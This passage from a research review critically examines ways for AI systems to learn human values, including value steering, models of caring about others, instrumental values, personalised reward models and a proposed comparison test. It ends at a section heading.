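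Their results support this claim only weakly. In the main experiments, they steered DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-4B with two, four or eight examples in the prompt. The gains ranged from −0.18, where steering backfired, to 0.83, but the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15 in all 48 combinations. Gemini's attitude to hedonism shifted by 0.83 at a tax of 0.13, while GPT-4o-mini's shifted by only 0.02 at a tax of 0.14. If steering caused the tax, I would expect the tax to be smaller where steering had almost no effect.

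This may be because Chen and Shen use rank correlations, which depend on the order of the changes but not their size, so tiny fluctuations can contribute as much as large shifts. A useful baseline would be the tax between two runs of the same unsteered model. The absolute figures are also hard to interpret, because the published formula includes each value's correlation with itself, which is always 1, and so can't give a result below 1. If Chen and Shen left those entries out, a tax of 0.12 would correspond to a typical correlation of about 0.04 between two values.

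They also compared two ways of training Qwen to give less weight to power. Preference optimisation achieved a gain of up to 0.125, while ordinary fine-tuning on examples never exceeded 0.029 and often moved the model the wrong way. The paper's discussion attributes the higher gain to ordinary fine-tuning, which contradicts its table.

Steering a model toward one value can also change others, and these side effects are not always harmful. Chen and Shen count them all as a "tax" because they make steering less precise. But if a user cares about tradition as much as security, an assistant that shifts toward both has come closer to her values. Comparing the changes with the user's profile would show which ones she would object to.

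### What steering shows about the dimensions

Chen and Shen report that the values most strongly tied to others were often conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on Schwartz's circle. They take this as a sign that models reproduce the structure of human values. Three values chosen at random from the ten would all be neighbours one time in twelve, so the pattern is suggestive at best. A value's tax also doesn't reflect whether its correlations are positive or negative, which is mainly what the circle describes.

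As with the moral foundations, language models could have learned Schwartz's circle of values from what people write, probably including a good deal about Schwartz. Finding even a clear circle inside a model would therefore not show that people are born with it.

Successful steering is even weaker evidence for Schwartz's list. Poole and Jahanbakhsh write that their method would work with any sufficiently well-defined list of values, including one drawn up by users. Kim and colleagues used the same techniques to steer models along Schwartz's values, moral foundations, rights and duties. Steering a model along a dimension shows that the dimension has a clear enough meaning in language, but not that the list is complete or would serve people better than another.

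Kim and colleagues came closest to testing usefulness, in an experiment that predicted how 22 demographic groups answer opinion surveys. They built a value profile for each group from 5% of the survey data, then gave it to a model and asked for the group's most common answer to each question. Compared with a prompt that only named the group, the profile raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3, from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4 and from 56.8% to 59.1% for GLM-4. For groups defined by region, however, it made Phi-4 and GLM-4 less accurate.

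The prompt that only named the group included none of the 5% of survey data used to build the profile. Some of the improvement could therefore come from information about how the group answers surveys, rather than from the value dimensions themselves. Giving a third version of the model a sample of the raw answers would distinguish between the two explanations.

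## Assuming how people reason about value instead of what they value

Panksepp, Curry, Haidt and Schwartz each give a learner a list of things that people value. A designer who distrusts such lists can instead make assumptions about how one value leads people to another. For example, people who care about someone usually want things to go well for that person, and people who want a result usually want whatever they think will bring it about. A learner can assume both without knowing in advance whom or what anyone cares about.

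### Caring about other people

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, model how a child learns whose interests people put first. They start from R_i(s), the welfare that person i has in situation s, and leave open what welfare consists of. It could be pleasure, knowledge, liberty or even purity. A completely selfish person cares only about her own R, while anyone else has a utility that includes other people's:

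U_i(s) = (1 − γ_i) R_i(s) + γ_i Σ_j c_ij R_j(s), summed over everyone except i

Here γ_i, between 0 and 1, sets how much person i cares about others in general, and c_ij sets how much she cares about person j in particular. The formula can apply recursively to its own results. Applying it a second time can describe a mother who wants her son's friend to do well because her son wants it.

Nobody could learn a separate c for every person on earth, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues derive it from relationships:

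c_ij = b_ij + Σ_p w_ip f_p(i,j)

The function f_p is 1 if relationship p holds between i and j, and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w_ip is how much i cares about that relationship, and b_ij is any attachment the relationships don't explain, such as love. The six relationships are self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (friends who return favours) and indirect reciprocity (a wider circle of people who cooperate). The six weights add up to 1, and γ is 1 minus the weight on self.

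Suppose Ruth has weights of 0.4 on self, 0.3 on kin, 0.15 on her in-group (her village), and 0.05 on each of the other three. She can give up 10 units of welfare so that someone else gains 30. Her net utility from doing so is 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × c × 30, or 18c − 4. The last column uses the Boltzmann model with α = 5, as in the paper's simulations.

| Who would gain | c | Ruth's net utility | Chance that she helps |
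|---|---|---|---|
| Her brother | 0.50 | +5.0 | Almost 100% |
| A friend in the village | 0.25 | +0.5 | 92% |
| Another villager | 0.20 | −0.4 | 12% |
| A foreign stranger | 0.05 | −3.1 | Almost 0% |

Ruth helps when the benefit times γc/(1 − γ) exceeds the cost. This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule for kin selection, with a learned number in place of genetic relatedness. For her brother, the learned number is 0.75, while his genetic relatedness to her is 0.5.

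### From one choice to a whole village

A child can observe who is related to whom and who belongs to which group, but has to infer reciprocity from behaviour. If Ruth helps one villager and refuses another, the first may be her friend.

The child can learn Ruth's weights in the same way. Suppose the child thinks Ruth's weights might be the other way round, with 0.15 on kin and 0.3 on village. Ruth then gives 10 units to her brother when she could have given 20 to a villager. This choice has a probability of 95% if she puts kin first and 0.25% if she puts the village first, so it multiplies the odds that she puts kin first by about 385. The child can also predict how Ruth would treat a cousin the child has never met.

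One choice reveals so much partly because the simulated people rarely choose the option they value less. At α = 5, they choose an option that is better by one unit of utility 99.3% of the time. If Ruth chose less reliably, with α = 0.5, the same choice would multiply the odds by only 1.6.

The model is hierarchical because individuals belong to groups that have norms of their own:

w_i ~ N(μ_g, Σ_g)

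This is the population model from the first section, except that each group g has its own average weights μ_g, which the learner estimates along with the individuals' weights. Suppose the weight on kin is measured from the human average, and village norms vary around that average with a variance of 1. Villagers vary around their village's norm with a variance of 0.25, and the child's estimate of any one villager has an error variance of 0.25. If the child's estimates for four villagers average +0.8, the child should expect +0.71 from a fifth, with a variance of 0.36. A child who treated the villagers as unrelated would still expect 0, with a variance of 1.25.

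Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups, each person with one relative. The learner saw 500, 1,000 or 2,000 decisions, mostly by its own family and group. It quickly learned those people's weights but remained uncertain about the other group's. It also worked out who belonged to the cooperative circle much faster than who was friends with whom, because friendships were rare.

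The paper describes this as learning from sparse data, but even the smallest run averages 25 decisions per person. The simulated people also chose by the same formula the learner assumed. The simulations therefore show that the inference works when its assumptions are true, but they don't show that children learn this way.

### How the learner's own weights change

The child also has to settle on weights of her own. In the model, "external alignment" draws her towards the weights of people she cares about. If she cares three times as much about her mother, whose weight on kin is 0.5, as about an uncle whose weight is 0.1, the compromise with the smallest squared error is 0.4. "Internal alignment" makes her principles fit her feelings about particular people. For example, a homophobic father who learns that his son is gay may reduce the weight he puts on his in-group, because his principles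 now undervalue someone he loves.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated both processes over many generations of people who began by favouring kin and group. When 25% of each generation formed a new attachment to a random person, impartial principles dominated after three generations. When people mostly formed attachments to those they already met often, this took about ten generations. Without internal alignment, there was little or no change. New affection within the group did not make an impartial society narrow again, but hatred could narrow an individual's values.

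They suggest building machines that acquire values in this way. An assistant that serves people needs only the first half of the theory, the part for inferring other people's weights. Giving it the second half would let its own values drift, as in Byrnes's dilemma, and a bad experience with one person could make it less impartial towards everyone.

### Moral Machine judgements

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) applied the hierarchical part of the theory to real judgements. The data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Each visitor sees 13 scenarios, in which either staying on course or swerving will kill someone. The scenarios combine twenty characters, who differ in age, sex, fitness, social status and species, with factors such as whether pedestrians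 are crossing on a red light. By October 2017, the site had over 30 million answers from more than 3 million people.

The model converts 24 counts of characters and factors into 18 abstract features, such as "old" or "doctor", and scores each outcome with a weighted sum of them. When someone saves a female doctor instead of a man, it attributes the choice partly to a weight on doctors and partly to a weight on women. It can then make predictions about choices involving male doctors, while a learner with a separate weight for each character would first need data on them. By the d/n rule, though, going from 24 numbers to 18 should cut sampling error by only about a quarter.

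Kim and colleagues also let weights, such as those on infants and pregnant women, correlate with each other, whereas the 2017 simulations treated weights as independent within a group.

To test the model, they took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 visitors. They trained on eight answers per person and predicted the other five, using samples of 4 to 128 people. They compared it with three simpler learners:

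| Learner | What gets a weight | Separate weights for each person? | Learns from other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters | No | Yes |
| Benchmark 2 | Abstract features | No | Yes |
| Benchmark 3 | Abstract features | Yes | No |
| Hierarchical model | Abstract features | Yes | Yes |

Every learner improved as the sample grew except benchmark 3, which learned about each person from only eight answers. Kim and colleagues report gains from abstraction, from individual weights and from the group, but they plot the accuracies without listing them. The hierarchical model also adds individual weights, the group and the correlations to benchmark 2 all at once.

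The "group" in this test was whichever visitors happened to be in the sample. The result therefore supports the idea that a learner can learn about one person from strangers, but it doesn't show that cultures have distinct norms that a learner can use.

In a separate analysis of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over scenarios where the model assigned about equal probability to both answers. Response times could therefore help a learner distinguish a strong preference from a mild one. They wouldn't reveal that a tea drinker secretly prefers coffee, since she could choose tea as quickly as someone who prefers it.

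### The list that remains

Both models still start from a list. The six relationships overlap heavily with Curry's rules about family, group and favours, and requiring their weights to be positive is itself a claim about human nature. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues consider some concern for others' welfare to be part of a universal core of morality. They cite studies of babies, but the best-known result in that field later failed to replicate.

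The list commits a designer to less than Schwartz's or Haidt's does, because it doesn't say what is good for anyone. But it can leave out something important. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues note that their model can't represent rewards in proportion to merit or effort, and that context changes what a relationship requires, as when a parent supervises a whole class on a school trip. They acknowledge that more structure speeds up learning but may exclude moral views that people hold.

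In the Moral Machine model, the researchers chose the 18 features, so the model will be wrong about any visitor whose reason is not among them. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) partly addresses this problem with a repeated procedure in which machine learning guides the design of a simple, readable model, so that the data determine more of the features. The paper demonstrates the procedure on the same dataset.

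### Values that follow from other values

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, assumes even less about what people care about. He begins with the fact that a learner will never see how a person behaves towards most of the outcomes that person cares about, which he calls the value generalization problem. People still infer each other's values easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because scorpions threaten health and nearly everyone values health.

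In his account, many values are instrumental, meaning that people hold them because of what they expect an outcome to lead to. The total value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ_x Impact(o,x)

where r(o) is its value for its own sake and each x is something it affects. His formula for Impact simplifies to

Impact(o,x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x|o) − P(x|not o)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs, and the full version counts only causal effects. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. Suppose she values having flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and thinks the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%. The impact is −100 × (0.04 − 0.10) = +6. If she also dislikes the injection, with r = −2, the vaccination is worth +4 to her. If she thought the vaccine raised her risk to 15%, it would be worth −7. A learner that knows her beliefs can explain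 both attitudes with the same dislike of flu.

The formula can count the same benefit twice. Suppose Miriam minds flu only because it would keep her off work. Flu and missing work then both have a V of −100, and the formula adds the vaccine's impact on each. A designer can avoid this by adding up r, instead of V, over everything the outcome affects.

De Font-Reaulx also infers in the opposite direction, from the vaccination to Miriam's wish to avoid flu. This inference is less secure because her employer may have required the vaccination, or she may not mind flu herself but want to protect her grandmother. The learner needs a prior over her reasons and a normative assumption about which of them count as her values.

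### When a learner mistakes a means for an end

De Font-Reaulx objects that inverse reinforcement learning, as usually practised, would treat vaccination as rewarding in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove how bad the results of this mistake can be. Their example has three states: an ordinary one with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and an end with a large reward. The end always leads back to the ordinary state, which takes a long time to leave.

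Suppose a man likes concerts but hates queueing for tickets. A day in the queue has a reward of −1 and a concert has a reward of 20, but after each concert he waits 100 days on average for the next chance to queue. A full round takes about 102 days and gives a total reward of 19, or 0.19 a day. His assistant has all the rewards right except that it assigns +1 to a day in the queue, because he so often chooses to queue. It calculates that going to concerts gives 0.21 a day and staying in the queue gives 1. It therefore keeps him in the queue forever, where his true reward is −1 a day, which is the worst possible result.

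A common way of learning rewards can produce this mistake even with unlimited data. People compare short pieces of behaviour, and the method assumes that they judge only the rewards they see. Marklund and colleagues show that if people also judge what is likely to follow, the method learns V instead of r when each piece is a single step, and a mixture of the two when the pieces are longer.

These results support de Font-Reaulx's case for representing means and ends separately. They also make the task look harder, because in the three-state example even a slight confusion between the two is enough to cause disaster. Marklund and colleagues have proved this only for that example, but they expect similar trouble wherever a means is easy to repeat and the end is not.

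### Catastrophes without a precedent

De Font-Reaulx claims that his approach could handle events that have never happened. People have had no chance to show how they feel about a new kind of catastrophe, but a learner could infer that they would oppose it because it would destroy things they already value. He therefore thinks a normal attitude to large catastrophes should be "easy to infer", though he hasn't tested this argument with an experiment.

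The claim holds up well for a plague that kills everyone. The plague reduces the probability of health, friendship and Liverpool scoring to zero, so its value is very negative on almost any list of basic values. The learner doesn't need data about plagues to work this out, and small errors in the weights won't make that value positive.

The learner would find it much harder to infer how bad the plague is. As the earlier example of four possible futures showed, an AI needs to know this before it can decide whether to accept a 1% risk of extinction. Instrumental values give only part of the answer. If humanity painlessly lost its fertility and died out after everyone alive had lived a full life, a childless woman of 80 would lose almost nothing that she has ever acted to protect. She may still be horrified because she has an intrinsic concern for humanity's future, but the learner can't derive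 that concern from her attitudes to flu and scorpions.

Some catastrophes would also satisfy the values already in the learner's model. If that model includes only health, comfort and pleasure, the learner will predict that people would welcome a world in which machines keep everyone healthy and pleasantly drugged. Most people would object because they also value running their own lives. Leaving out this value might cause few errors in ordinary life, since people who control their own lives tend to be healthier and happier too. The omission would become apparent only when new technology could keep people healthy and happy without that control.

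The formula also uses the person's probabilities, but she may have no beliefs about a technology she has never heard of, or may wrongly think it harmless. To predict that she would oppose it, the learner has to substitute its own beliefs for hers. De Font-Reaulx raises the same problem with a man who smokes only because he thinks smoking is harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke. The learner can't avoid that question when the catastrophe is unprecedented.

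### People whose values don't follow from their reasons

The approach also assumes that people revise their instrumental values when their beliefs change. Vaccination doesn't fit this assumption neatly. According to *Does correcting myths about the flu vaccine work?*, 43% of the American public believed that the flu vaccine could give them flu. Correcting the myth reduced both that belief and people's worries about safety. In Miriam's formula, this should make vaccination more attractive. But the correction made people who were already very worried about side effects less likely to say they intended to get vaccinated.

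A defender could add another x to the sum, for other dangers that the correction may have reminded these people of, but a learner that can always add a hidden reason after the fact will predict very little. The reasons also extend well beyond disease. *Belief correlations with parental vaccine hesitancy*, by Matthews, Nowak and colleagues, surveyed a national sample of parents and found that beliefs, even those unrelated to vaccines or health, predicted hesitancy better than demographics, social networks or scientific reasoning did. This fits the idea that attitudes depend on a web of beliefs, but the web is much larger than in Miriam's example.

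Nobody appears to have tested whether a learner that models means and ends predicts people's attitudes to new outcomes better than a statistical model given the same answers. The closest recent evidence concerns whether people reason consistently enough for such models to work. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years of life gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up repeatedly in every session. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions.

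On average, people changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved many trade-offs. The Boltzmann model can account for this, because someone with fixed weights could still choose the patient they score lower one time in ten. But Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, and these models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Ordinary noise would reduce agreement equally however far apart the sessions were, so at least some people's weights, or their way of using them, seem to have changed.

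Keswani and colleagues found that some participants had begun to consider fewer features, while others seemed to vary at random. Prediction error rates were 5–16% higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for stable people, and the errors grew over time. The instability could be greater in the general population, since people who return for three sessions and pass every check are probably more careful than most.

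A learner could allow for this by letting each person's weights change over time and giving older answers less influence. It would then track changes in a participant's answers whether they came from thinking harder about kidney patients or from getting tired of reading about them.

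## Dimensions learned from data, and how to test a theory against them

In every proposal so far, a researcher chose at least some of the dimensions. The main alternative is to estimate both the dimensions and their weights from people's choices. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRe* that dimensions chosen in advance, such as demographics or personality traits, sort people into categories and can miss the differences within each category.

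Most of this work concerns reward models for chatbots. The reward of answer y to question x for person u is

r_u(x,y) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k(x,y)

This is the weighted sum from the first section, except that nobody decides what the features φ stand for. The model predicts choices between two answers the same way the Boltzmann model predicted choices between tea and coffee, and training adjusts the features until they explain as many people's choices as possible.

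The features can be learned because people share them. Suppose 1,000 people could each judge 10,000 pairs of answers. A table of their preferences would have ten million entries. If six features explain all these preferences, 66,000 numbers determine the whole table, six for each pair and six for each person. The learner can then fill in most of the table from a small part of it.

Bose and colleagues get their features from a pretrained reward model, which turns each answer into a long list of numbers called an embedding. In the simplest version, every feature is a weighted sum of those numbers. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) similarly proposes a large set of shared parameters and a much smaller set for each person. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) instead gives each person a separate adjustment to the reward model and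 makes all the adjustments share one small matrix.

Even a learned model can contain a hard constraint. *LoRe* requires each person's weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1, so with a single feature it cannot represent someone who dislikes what others like. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) tested LoRe on simulated people with opposed tastes. It predicted 51% of their choices with one feature and 89% with two, since the second could be the reverse of the first. A model that allowed negative weights reached 89% with one feature.

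### Learning a new person's weights

For a new person, the system keeps the features fixed and estimates only her weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, usually with a penalty on large weights that acts as a soft prior.

Suppose there are two features, and a woman sees two answers that differ by 2 on the first and not at all on the second. She picks the one that scores higher on the first. If the penalty is half the sum of her squared weights, the best estimate of her first weight solves w = 2/(1 + e^(2w)), which gives about 0.52. The estimate of her second weight stays at 0. The system should next show her two answers that differ on the second feature, because her first choice gave no information about that weight.

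In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) always ask about the pair of responses whose predicted preference is most uncertain. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones.

The penalty in this example pulls the weights towards zero. A learner that has seen other people could instead pull them towards typical values. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating each person's weights in isolation and for keeping a single best guess with no measure of uncertainty. In the terms of the first section, those methods learn φ but don't use μ or Σ.

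### Simulated people and real ones

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their method mainly on 84 users simulated by a language model. Each simulated user had two traits, such as a preference for short answers, drawn from seven pairs of opposites. Eldagla and colleagues used real choices from Community Alignment, a dataset in which 15,000 people in five countries judged chatbot answers. They fitted the features on 140 people and then adapted to 60 others.

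| Comparisons from the new person | Simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues | Real people, Eldagla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 83% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 85% | not tested |
| 25 | not tested | 66.3% |
| 50 | not tested | 66.1% |

The columns use different measures. The second column gives plain accuracy. The first paper's text describes its figures as a measure of how well the model separates preferred answers from rejected ones, while the table's caption calls them win rates. Guessing would score 50% on any of these measures.

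More importantly, personal weights did not improve on a model that ignores individual differences. Eldagla and colleagues split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. For the 60 new people, the shared part alone gave 66.6% accuracy, higher than personal weights learned from any number of comparisons, though the gap was under one percentage point at 25 and 50 comparisons. Personal weights also made no difference for the people in the training data, even those with more than 200 comparisons each.

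*LoRe* had reported much better results. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released *LoRe* code stored preferred answers as plain text and rejected answers as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could reach about 98% accuracy using the punctuation alone. With both answers in the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%. Eldagla and colleagues say private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that this bug affected the published figures.

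To check whether personal differences were missing because the method can't detect them, Eldagla and colleagues planted artificial ones. They found that the method can detect strong differences in small samples. In a simulated population, a person's own direction predicted 91% of her choices, while a single shared direction predicted 52%. In PRISM, a dataset of real judgements from 1,500 people in 75 countries, planting two opposed groups raised accuracy from 54% to 83% with about 15 comparisons per person.

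Both checks, however, defined the planted preferences as directions within the embeddings. The embeddings come from a reward model that gives one score for everybody, and its training may have discarded the features on which real people disagree. People may also want mostly the same things from a chatbot, or much of their disagreement may be noise.

In one encouraging study with real people, Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to make 15 choices each, used those choices to fit each person's weights, and then had them compare personalised answers with GPT-4o's standard ones. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). But nobody saw an answer tailored to someone else, so the result could reflect tastes that most volunteers shared, such as a preference for longer answers.

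### What learned dimensions lose

Learned features have no names, and the data don't determine which features the model should use. Suppose a woman's reward is c + 0.5f, where c is how concise an answer is and f is how formal it is. A model with the features c + f and c − f could give her weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and produce the same rewards. If weights can be negative, infinitely many sets of features fit equally well. More data on her choices would show more precisely what she prefers, but not which set of features is the real one.

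This makes the model harder to correct. A woman who reads that her assistant gives security a low weight can object, but she can't do much with a low weight on feature 3. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 read the answers that scored highest and lowest on each feature and suggest a label. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to the traits the researchers had built into the simulated users, but with real data there are no known traits to check the labels against.

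Labels can also depend on who supplies them. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs of texts that differed in one quality, such as confidence, and derived a direction from each model's pairs. Across six qualities, the cosine between the two models' directions averaged 0.67. For repetition it was −0.25, meaning the directions pointed slightly away from each other. A theory's dimensions have the same weakness once a designer turns them into directions. Yu and colleagues built their moral foundations from scenarios that a language model had mostly written, so another writer might have produced a somewhat different direction for "loyalty".

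Learned dimensions may not transfer to new data. The shared directions from PRISM and Community Alignment had a cosine of only 0.03, although their scores for the same answers correlated at 0.61. On Community Alignment, the PRISM direction predicted 59.8% of choices, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model and 70.5% for the direction fitted to that dataset. Within one dataset, the scores were stable even though the directions were not. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted directions separately to two halves of the Community Alignment users, the directions had a cosine of 0.37, but their scores correlated at 0.92.

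The most serious drawback of learning dimensions from data is that they can miss values that few people hold. If one person in 1,000 puts a weight of 3 on her religious duties and everyone else puts 0, that feature adds about 0.009 to the variance of people's weights. A feature whose weights have a standard deviation of 1 adds 1. A model limited to six features will leave the religious one out, along with any concern held only by people who never took part. A theory drawn from ethnographies of many societies might include such concerns. Learned dimensions can also miss values that everyone holds if the questions never raise them. For example, people seldom ask a chatbot to choose between their freedom and their survival.

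### Similarity as a prior

Data can supply structure without supplying dimensions. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, used people's judgements of which actions are alike. Their learner predicts the value of an action x as

v(x) = Σ_i a_i k(x, x_i)

where k(x, x_i) is the similarity between x and an action it has already tried, and the learner fits the numbers a_i to the feedback it gets. If someone penalises it for stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, it should also become wary of refusing to pay a taxi driver. Whether it does depends on k.

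They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions and recruited 400 people. Half of them rated how similar pairs of actions were, and the other half rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten aspects of value:

- morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty and compassion
- enjoyability and difficulty
- effects on popularity and on social status

The learner made 1,000 choices from 25 of the actions, with ten available each time, and received a noisy version of the average human rating after each choice. Wynn and colleagues then tested it on the other 25 actions. They repeated this with similarities from 20 language models, whose agreement with human similarity judgements ranged from 0.06 to 0.40.

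On the new actions, learners with more human-like similarities took fewer bad actions (those rated below 50) for every value except difficulty. The correlations ranged from −0.22 for enjoyability to −0.69 for morality. During learning, they earned higher average ratings on all ten values but took fewer bad actions on only six. They took slightly more on morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. Wynn and colleagues explain that these learners chose more actions rated just under 50 and far fewer rated near 0.

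Two further experiments make it more likely that the similarities themselves were responsible. When Wynn and colleagues gradually shifted each embedding model's similarities towards the human ones, its results improved. When they replaced the human similarities with ones based on the length of each description, the number of bad actions on morality rose from 38 to 594 in 1,000 choices. A learner using these length-based similarities that lost points for stealing the quarter would become less likely to choose wearing a costume to a costume party, because the two descriptions are almost equally long.

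In simulations with similarities corrupted by varying amounts, a method using poor enough similarities did worse than a standard method that used none. A bad structured prior can therefore be worse than no structured prior, at least over a limited number of trials.

A later version of the paper adds nine chatbots, which chose actions after reading the earlier rewards. Most averaged fewer than one immoral action per run, so the task is too easy to be much of a test for current systems. The original result is also based on average ratings from English-speaking Americans. It shows that human similarity judgements help a learner find a group's values, but the study didn't test whether they help it find an individual's values.

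### A fair comparison

A theory deserves a place in a learner if it predicts people better than the alternatives do with the same evidence. To find out, researchers could extend the test suggested for the moral foundations to any theory. They would score a large set of options on, say, 100 narrow features and give the same people's judgements to four versions of one learner:

- **Theory.** The learner groups the features as the theory does and gives each group one weight.
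- **Learned.** It derives the same number of dimensions from the choices of a separate set of people.
- **Random.** It uses groups of the same sizes as the theory's but shuffles the features among them. Researchers should repeat this many times, in case one shuffle is lucky.
- **None.** It gives each feature its own weight, with an ordinary penalty on large weights.

The test also needs a fifth learner that treats everyone as average, as the result from Community Alignment shows. If none of the other four beats it, the data contain no personal differences that these learners can use, so the data can't be used to tell which list is best.

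Researchers would measure accuracy after 5, 50 and 500 judgements from each new person. They should run this test three times, holding out people from the same population, then whole cultures, then kinds of situation. They should also vary how many people's choices are used to learn the dimensions. If the learned dimensions need choices from 10,000 people to match the theory's accuracy, that number is a fair measure of the theory's value.

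Suppose a theory has seven dimensions but leaves out something that adds 0.3 to the error. Ignoring constants, the d/n rule gives a rough estimate of 7/50 + 0.3 = 0.44 for its error after 50 judgements, compared with 100/50 = 2 for the learner without structure. After 500 judgements, the theory's error is about 0.31 and the other learner's is 0.2. A researcher who stopped at 50 judgements would therefore recommend the theory without seeing the omission that shows up by 500.

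| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Theory leads at 5 judgements and the others catch up by 500 | The theory is useful as a soft prior |
| Theory and random groups do equally well | Any short list would have helped as much |
| Theory falls behind and stays behind | It lacks a dimension or merges two that people treat separately |
| Learned dimensions win on new people but lose on new cultures | They fit the sample, and the theory covers more of humanity |
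| Theory wins only in familiar situations | Its dimensions summarise habits and don't explain new choices |

When a theory still predicts less accurately than the learned dimensions, researchers could add those dimensions to it one at a time until it predicts as well as they do. The options that each added dimension separates most sharply would suggest what the theory is missing.

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, so the test should also let each learner act and record the harm it does while learning. Counting bad actions is too crude, as the four exceptions in the similarity experiment show. If one learner takes two actions rated 49 and 48 and another takes one action rated 5, the first has more errors. Adding up how far each bad action falls below 50 gives 3 for the first learner and 45 for the second, which is much closer to what a person living with the system would care about.

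No learner will reach 100% accuracy, because people don't always repeat their own answers, as the kidney study showed. Some questions should therefore appear twice to show how high a score is possible. The samples must also be large, because with accuracy near 66%, it takes about 9,000 test judgements to reduce the standard error to half a percentage point.

Several studies have run parts of this comparison. Eldagla and colleagues compared personal weights with shared ones at up to 50 judgements. Wynn and colleagues compared relevant structure with irrelevant structure and counted harmful choices. The Moral Machine modelling study compared abstract features with separate characters, using eight answers per person. None compared a theory's dimensions with learned ones for the same people.

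### Sorting 140 statements

Few volunteers would answer 500 separate questions, but sorting statements is quicker. In a Q-sort, a person arranges statements in columns from most to least important, with a fixed number of places in each column. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people from 22 countries sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, with eight statements in each end column and 28 in the middle one. The median participant took 44 minutes. Each sort implies about 8,500 comparisons between statements in different columns, though these comparisons are far from independent.

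Zheng and colleagues then looked for groups of people with similar orderings. They found three, which they call Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). Removing any one person barely changed the groups, but that doesn't show that another 35 people would produce the same three, especially since the participants came from personal networks.

The orderings fit poorly with the theory behind the statements, which labels each statement with one of Schwartz's nineteen values. In the largest group's profile, the top eight statements come from six values. Two of the top eight and six of the bottom eight are labelled as concern for all people, so a learner with one weight for that value would reproduce the profile poorly. The bottom eight include the statements that unequal pay for the same work is unjust and that a just society must protect civil liberties.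 The instructions describe this column as "extremely unacceptable", which is surely not what most of these people think. Nearly all the statements are easy to agree with, and the rules force 56 of them into the negative columns. A low position therefore means that a statement is less important than the rest, and a designer who turned it into a negative weight would make the same mistake as with centred scores.

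Twelve language models each did the same task 20 times. Their average orderings correlated only weakly with those of even the closest human group, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same ordering every time but still matched people badly. Rewording the instructions for GPT-5.1 produced an ordering that correlated at only 0.10 with its original one, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

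The match was also weak on the study's main measure, which compares how the statements relate to one another for people and for models. The human relations come from differences between individuals, whereas a model's come from differences between its repeated runs. A low score may therefore only mean that a model's random variation doesn't resemble human disagreement. Two models had no score because they gave the same ordering every time.

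The set of statements would need work before anyone used it to compare Schwartz's dimensions with learned ones. It has 42 statements about concern for all people, one about pleasure, and none about stimulation, humility or power over resources. A learner can't find a dimension that no statement covers, and a theory that includes that dimension does no better in the comparison.

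## From value scores to a reward for people who disagree

Even if one list of dimensions did best in the comparison described above and everybody accepted it, an AI system that serves several people would still lack a reward function. People who agree on the dimensions can disagree about how much each one matters and about what counts as care or fairness in a particular case.

For example, suppose two sisters are deciding whether their father should move into a nursing home. If both think that caring for him means keeping him safe, but one puts more weight on keeping her job, they disagree about w, the weights in the weighted sum. They could also give care the same weight and still quarrel, because one thinks it means keeping him safe and the other thinks it means letting him stay in his own house. In that case, they disagree about φ.

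A learner that assumes that a value means the same thing to everyone will mistake a disagreement about what the value means for one about how much weight it deserves. If its care score measures safety and the second sister turns down the safer option, it will infer that she cares less about her father.

### Learning what a value means and how much it counts

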